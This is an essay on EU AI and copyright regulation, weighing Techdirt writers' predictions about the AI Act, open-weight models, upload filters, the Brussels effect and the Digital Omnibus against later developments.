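Moody's July 2026 Techdirt post concerns powerful open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that people can run on a personal computer or even a phone. He argues that the Copyright Directive rests on the assumption that people would share material through a few large companies that could be controlled, such as Google and Facebook. Millions of people now use open tools to create things together, he writes, and he sees "no easy way to police that". He is not surprised that even the AI Act is being left behind.

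Much of this comes from a post on the legal blog IPKat, *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright* (Jenkins, 2026). Jenkins describes pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people offer versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL that draw in the style of Tintin. Low-rank adaptation reduces the computing needed to make these versions, because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Qwen models, from China, can then help arrange the pictures into a strip and supply dialogue. Running a model at home also likely removes the filters that make an online service refuse some requests.

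Moody repeats a mistake about the AI Act from Jenkins, who writes that people running models locally no longer share their data with AI companies, "and by extension, rightsholders through Article 53(c)". That provision only requires a copyright policy, which gives rightsholders no data about what users do, online or at home. The training-data summary doesn't provide that data either. When people run models locally, rightsholders do lose a company that could refuse a request or respond to a complaint.

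The original developer's duties don't depend on where people run the model. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market, so a Chinese company that does this needs a copyright policy and a summary. Open-source systems must also mark synthetic content, as Osborne points out. The AI Office can fine a developer or require it to recall a model. But enforcement may be awkward, because the open-source exemption also excuses foreign developers from appointing an EU representative. If a developer's terms rule out European use, whoever builds the model into a product for Europe becomes responsible for it.

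An order to the developer won't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that nobody can recall released weights and that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate. A hobbyist who makes a Tintin add-on would almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold, so wouldn't take on a provider's duties. The Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use either. The same would be true of public AI. Moody hopes such models will reassure people who worry about how AI is used, but a university that publishes its weights also gives up control over how they are used.

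Moody is right that the Act doesn't apply to a model run on a private laptop, but lawmakers aimed it at companies and institutions and left copying by individuals to copyright law, which still applies at home. Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content* explains that many sellers of closed models promise to cover customers whose output leads to a copyright claim, while open-weight licences typically disclaim all liability. The risk then falls on whoever runs the model. A business that uses such a model to make advertisements is easy enough to find and sue, and anyone who posts Tintin pictures on a large platform is still subject to the Directive's rules there. Moody's argument is strongest for pictures that never leave the user's machine, which probably do rightsholders the least harm.

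## Did Techdirt expect European rules to spread abroad or to drive AI companies away?

Glyn Moody expected European rules to drive AI companies away. In his October 2023 post for Techdirt, he wrote that Parliament's amendment on training data would "inevitably encourage" AI companies to set up elsewhere. He predicted that "the EU will become a backwater for AI" if the final text still required a summary of all the copyrighted material used in training.

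The negotiators dropped the reference to copyrighted material, so the condition was never strictly met. But they kept the duty to publish a summary, and Moody's reasoning should still apply to it, though less strongly. If disclosure is expensive, developers have a reason to go where it isn't required. He set no date and didn't define "backwater", so his prediction is hard to test.

### Leaving Europe without escaping its rules

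The rival expectation, that European rules would spread abroad, is known as the "Brussels effect", a term coined by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford. Columbia Business School's *Hey US Tech, Here Comes the Brussels Effect* explains that most multinationals accept the EU's terms because it is one of the world's largest consumer markets, and often apply them everywhere because running several systems costs more. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which several of the largest technology firms follow at least partly worldwide.

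In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish two ways European rules can spread abroad. Companies may change the products they sell outside Europe (a de facto effect), or other governments may adopt similar laws (a de jure effect). Writing before ChatGPT's release, they tentatively thought both were likely for parts of the AI Act.

Moody's forecast and Bradford's theory can both be right, because the forecast is about where companies work and the theory is about whose rules they follow. If a Paris start-up moved its engineers and servers to Texas but kept selling its model in Germany, Europe would lose the jobs, as Moody feared. The company would still have to publish a summary of its training data, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and people in Texas could read that summary too.

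This is a problem for Moody's argument, because moving doesn't remove the burden he complained about. A developer can avoid providing the summary only by giving up its European customers.

Copyright gives AI companies a better reason to move, because it is territorial. American law normally governs copying a novel onto a server in Texas, and the European opt-out has no direct force there. Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage through lower copyright standards abroad. It says that any provider selling a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever the training happened.

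Critics object that this stretches copyright beyond Europe's borders, and that a recital can't create a duty the articles don't contain. Defenders usually reply that the EU is only setting a condition of sale, as it does for toys made in China. That seems the better reading of the duty to have a copyright policy. But a condition of sale doesn't make copying done in Texas an infringement of European copyright, so an author would have to hope that the AI Office acts.

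In its March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament went further and asked for EU copyright law itself to apply to models trained abroad. Szpunar (2026) discusses whether it can in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which concerns the case between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, since nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. If the judges agree, they can decide the case without settling whether EU copyright law applies to training abroad. He does think that EU law can govern the chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality.

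No Techdirt writer seems to have applied the Brussels effect to AI. Mike Masnick's August 2026 post on watermarks comes closest. Anthropic's decision to mark Claude's output worldwide fits the definition of a de facto Brussels effect, but Masnick's argument is about the harm to users.

### The upload filters

Moody's pessimism followed years of writing about Article 17 of the Copyright Directive (Article 13 in the draft), which makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they do enough to prevent them. In practice, platforms need software that checks what users upload.

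In Techdirt's *Could Article 13's Upload Filters Be Thrown Out*, published in April 2019 just after the directive passed, Moody looked for ways to overturn it. CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, requires both sides to limit the liability of online intermediaries for copyright infringement, and bars them from making this protection conditional on a service monitoring its users. Moody wondered whether this ruled out the upload filters. He called it only "an intriguing possibility", and it was unlikely to work, because under CETA's own terms nobody can invoke the agreement directly in domestic courts.

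Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike out Article 17 for violating freedom of expression. The court dismissed the challenge in April 2022 but set two limits, as Moody reported in Techdirt's *Top EU Court Hands Down Judgment On Upload Filters*. A filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression, and governments can't require platforms to block material if the platforms would first have to make their own legal assessment. Moody argued that no filter can make the distinction reliably, since software can't judge parody or criticism. He expected the judgment to lead to years of litigation.

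Putting the directive into national law also went badly. Techdirt's *The EU Copyright Directive Is So Bad* noted in 2022 that, nearly a year after the deadline, only twelve of the 27 member states had done it, eight of them after a reprimand from the Commission. Moody returned to the subject on Techdirt in July 2026, citing COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), which found that many states had not fully implemented the limits on press publishers' new right over online uses of their articles. Some states don't apply their ordinary copyright exceptions to that right, so newspapers there have more protection than novelists. Moody added that most governments hadn't even tried to specify how upload filters should work.

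He calls the fragmentation ironic, since the directive was supposed to make the law consistent across Europe, and he has a point. But the episode is poor evidence that regulation drives companies away. YouTube didn't leave, and it had been running its own filter, Content ID, since 2007. The national laws also differ partly because each of the 27 member states has to write a directive into its own law, while the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly.

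### Masnick on who pays

In Techdirt's *The EU Wants To Grow Homegrown Tech* (2026), Masnick wrote that Europe has "mostly itself to blame" for depending on American and Chinese platforms. He was responding to the European Commission's June plan for "tech sovereignty", and quoted an April column from The Economist at length.

The remark about AI in that Techdirt post comes from a column in The Economist, which says that boasting in 2021 about regulating AI, before the public had tried ChatGPT, was no way to grow European AI champions. The column also argues that Google or OpenAI can easily absorb the cost of complicated data-protection rules, while smaller European rivals can't. Masnick quotes all this with approval, but his own examples come from rules for online platforms.

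Masnick has long criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, though he thinks it mostly got liability for users' posts right. His main target is the Court of Justice. He says its December 2025 ruling in Russmedia, a GDPR case, effectively requires platforms to scan uploads for sensitive personal data about other people. He thinks a second ruling, in the WebGroup case, suggests that a site may be liable for whatever its algorithm recommends. He expects that only companies the size of Google, Meta and TikTok could bear that risk.

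Moody predicted that AI companies would leave Europe. Masnick expected the American giants to stay, pay for compliance and face fewer competitors, which is compatible with a Brussels effect. Masnick's forecast seems more plausible for rules with large fixed costs, such as scanning every upload. It fits the training-data summary requirement less well, because small European developers have written some of the best summaries.

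### Has Europe become a backwater?

Europe is behind in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. It put private AI investment in the United States that year at $109 billion. But these figures predate the summary duty, which began to apply in August 2025, so the duty could explain them only if developers were already avoiding Europe in anticipation.

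In September 2025, after the AI Act had taken effect, the French developer Mistral announced that it had raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. The sum was large for Europe but much smaller than the $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced in March. Mistral's round suggests that the Act didn't drive investors away, though one company's success is weak evidence that Europe is catching up.

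Some economists share part of Moody's worry. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* argues that copyright duties reduce the data available for training and raise its price. The Brussels think tank also criticises the requirement to disclose where datasets came from. But disclosure costs the same wherever a developer has its offices, which is a difficulty for Moody's argument.

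The best-known cases of companies holding products back from Europe involved laws other than the AI Act. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. It launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred European companies from using the versions that process images, a decision reportedly connected with the GDPR.

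These cases support a milder version of Moody's claim. European law can delay products by most of a year, and it kept some European businesses from building on a Llama model at all. But the cases don't support his claim about the summary, because neither company gave the summary as its reason.

Most large developers chose to cooperate with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while xAI signed only one chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, but didn't leave Europe over it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published training-data summaries, though poor ones. A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Signing is a fairly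 easy way to reassure a regulator, so the number is weak evidence of how burdensome companies find the rules, but it suggests they plan to stay in the market.

By then Austria hoped to bring top AI labs to the EU, as Toma (2026) describes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. American politics was disrupting companies such as Anthropic, and legal stability had started to look like an advantage. As Toma's title suggests, that stability may not be enough without computing power, most of which is in America.

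### Few copies of the Act

The prediction that other countries would copy EU law, known as the Brussels effect, has held up little better than the prediction that Europe would become a backwater. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that few countries have copied the Act. Peru has two laws on the European model, though analysts doubt it has the means to enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting anything similar. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" systems and requires labels on generated content, but it is much lighter than the EU's.

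Marco Almada, writing in the Network Law Review, also expects the EU's influence on AI law to be limited, but warns that a firm answer will require more evidence. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers a less competitive view, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other.

Jones Day's *Navigating Copyright in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the UK government rejected a copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, like the one in Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive. Both the creative industries and AI developers doubted that this approach would work in practice.

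California, where companies leaving Europe would be most likely to go, has a rule similar to the one Moody singled out. Since January 2026, a state law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. California may not have copied this from Europe, but a start-up that moved there from Paris to avoid the requirement would still have to publish a summary.

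Another Californian bill, A.B. 412, comes closer to the full list that Moody feared, because it would make developers list all the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that this is practically impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against, he says, and some owners register software without showing anyone the code. His complaint is nearly the same as Moody's, but he predicts that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies rather than make them move.

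### Bradford's explanation for Europe's lag

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes Europe's lag less to regulation than to weak capital markets, a fragmented single market, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. An AI start-up may need hundreds of millions of euros for computing before it earns anything. European banks prefer to lend against assets such as buildings, which a software company doesn't have, and European venture funds are much smaller than American ones. Harsh bankruptcy laws also give people more reason to stay in salaried jobs, because the founder of a failed company may carry its debts for years.

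The timing supports her argument, because American companies dominated search, social media and cloud computing well before the GDPR applied in 2018, let alone the AI Act. A post on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, compares cutting back the rules in the hope of getting AI with pulling out your own teeth for the tooth fairy.

But the rules also have costs. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, as saying that the GDPR has raised data costs for European businesses by 20 per cent relative to American ones. It also cites research linking the law to lower funding for start-ups. Bradford's causes probably explain most of a gap this large, but that doesn't show that any particular rule is worth its cost, which is what Moody was asking about the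 summary.

The Economist column that Masnick quotes partly agrees with Bradford. It blames regulation but also says European firms lacked scale because the fragmented single market made it hard to grow beyond their home countries.

### What the Digital Omnibus concedes

The European Commission made some concessions to its critics on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Parliament and then the member states' governments approved the part on AI in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

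The Omnibus's main concession is more time. It delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also eases some requirements for certain categories of business and gives the makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

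The delay happened partly because the EU wasn't ready. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk rules by following official technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for writing them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the first standard had only just appeared. Without the standards, a company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and might have had to redo the work later. So the delay saves companies some money, even if the final requirements stay the same.

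Draghi had called for a suspension of the high-risk rules, but critics who wanted that have mostly got a later start date instead. Raposo, who considers those rules excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The amending law also adds prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

The Omnibus does nothing to address Moody's complaint. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it doesn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, so the training-data summary requirement stayed the same, and its enforcement began six days after the amendments took effect. The wider package also proposed changes to the GDPR, including a clearer legal basis for training AI on personal data. That proposal is more relevant to the products Meta held back than anything in the AI Omnibus.
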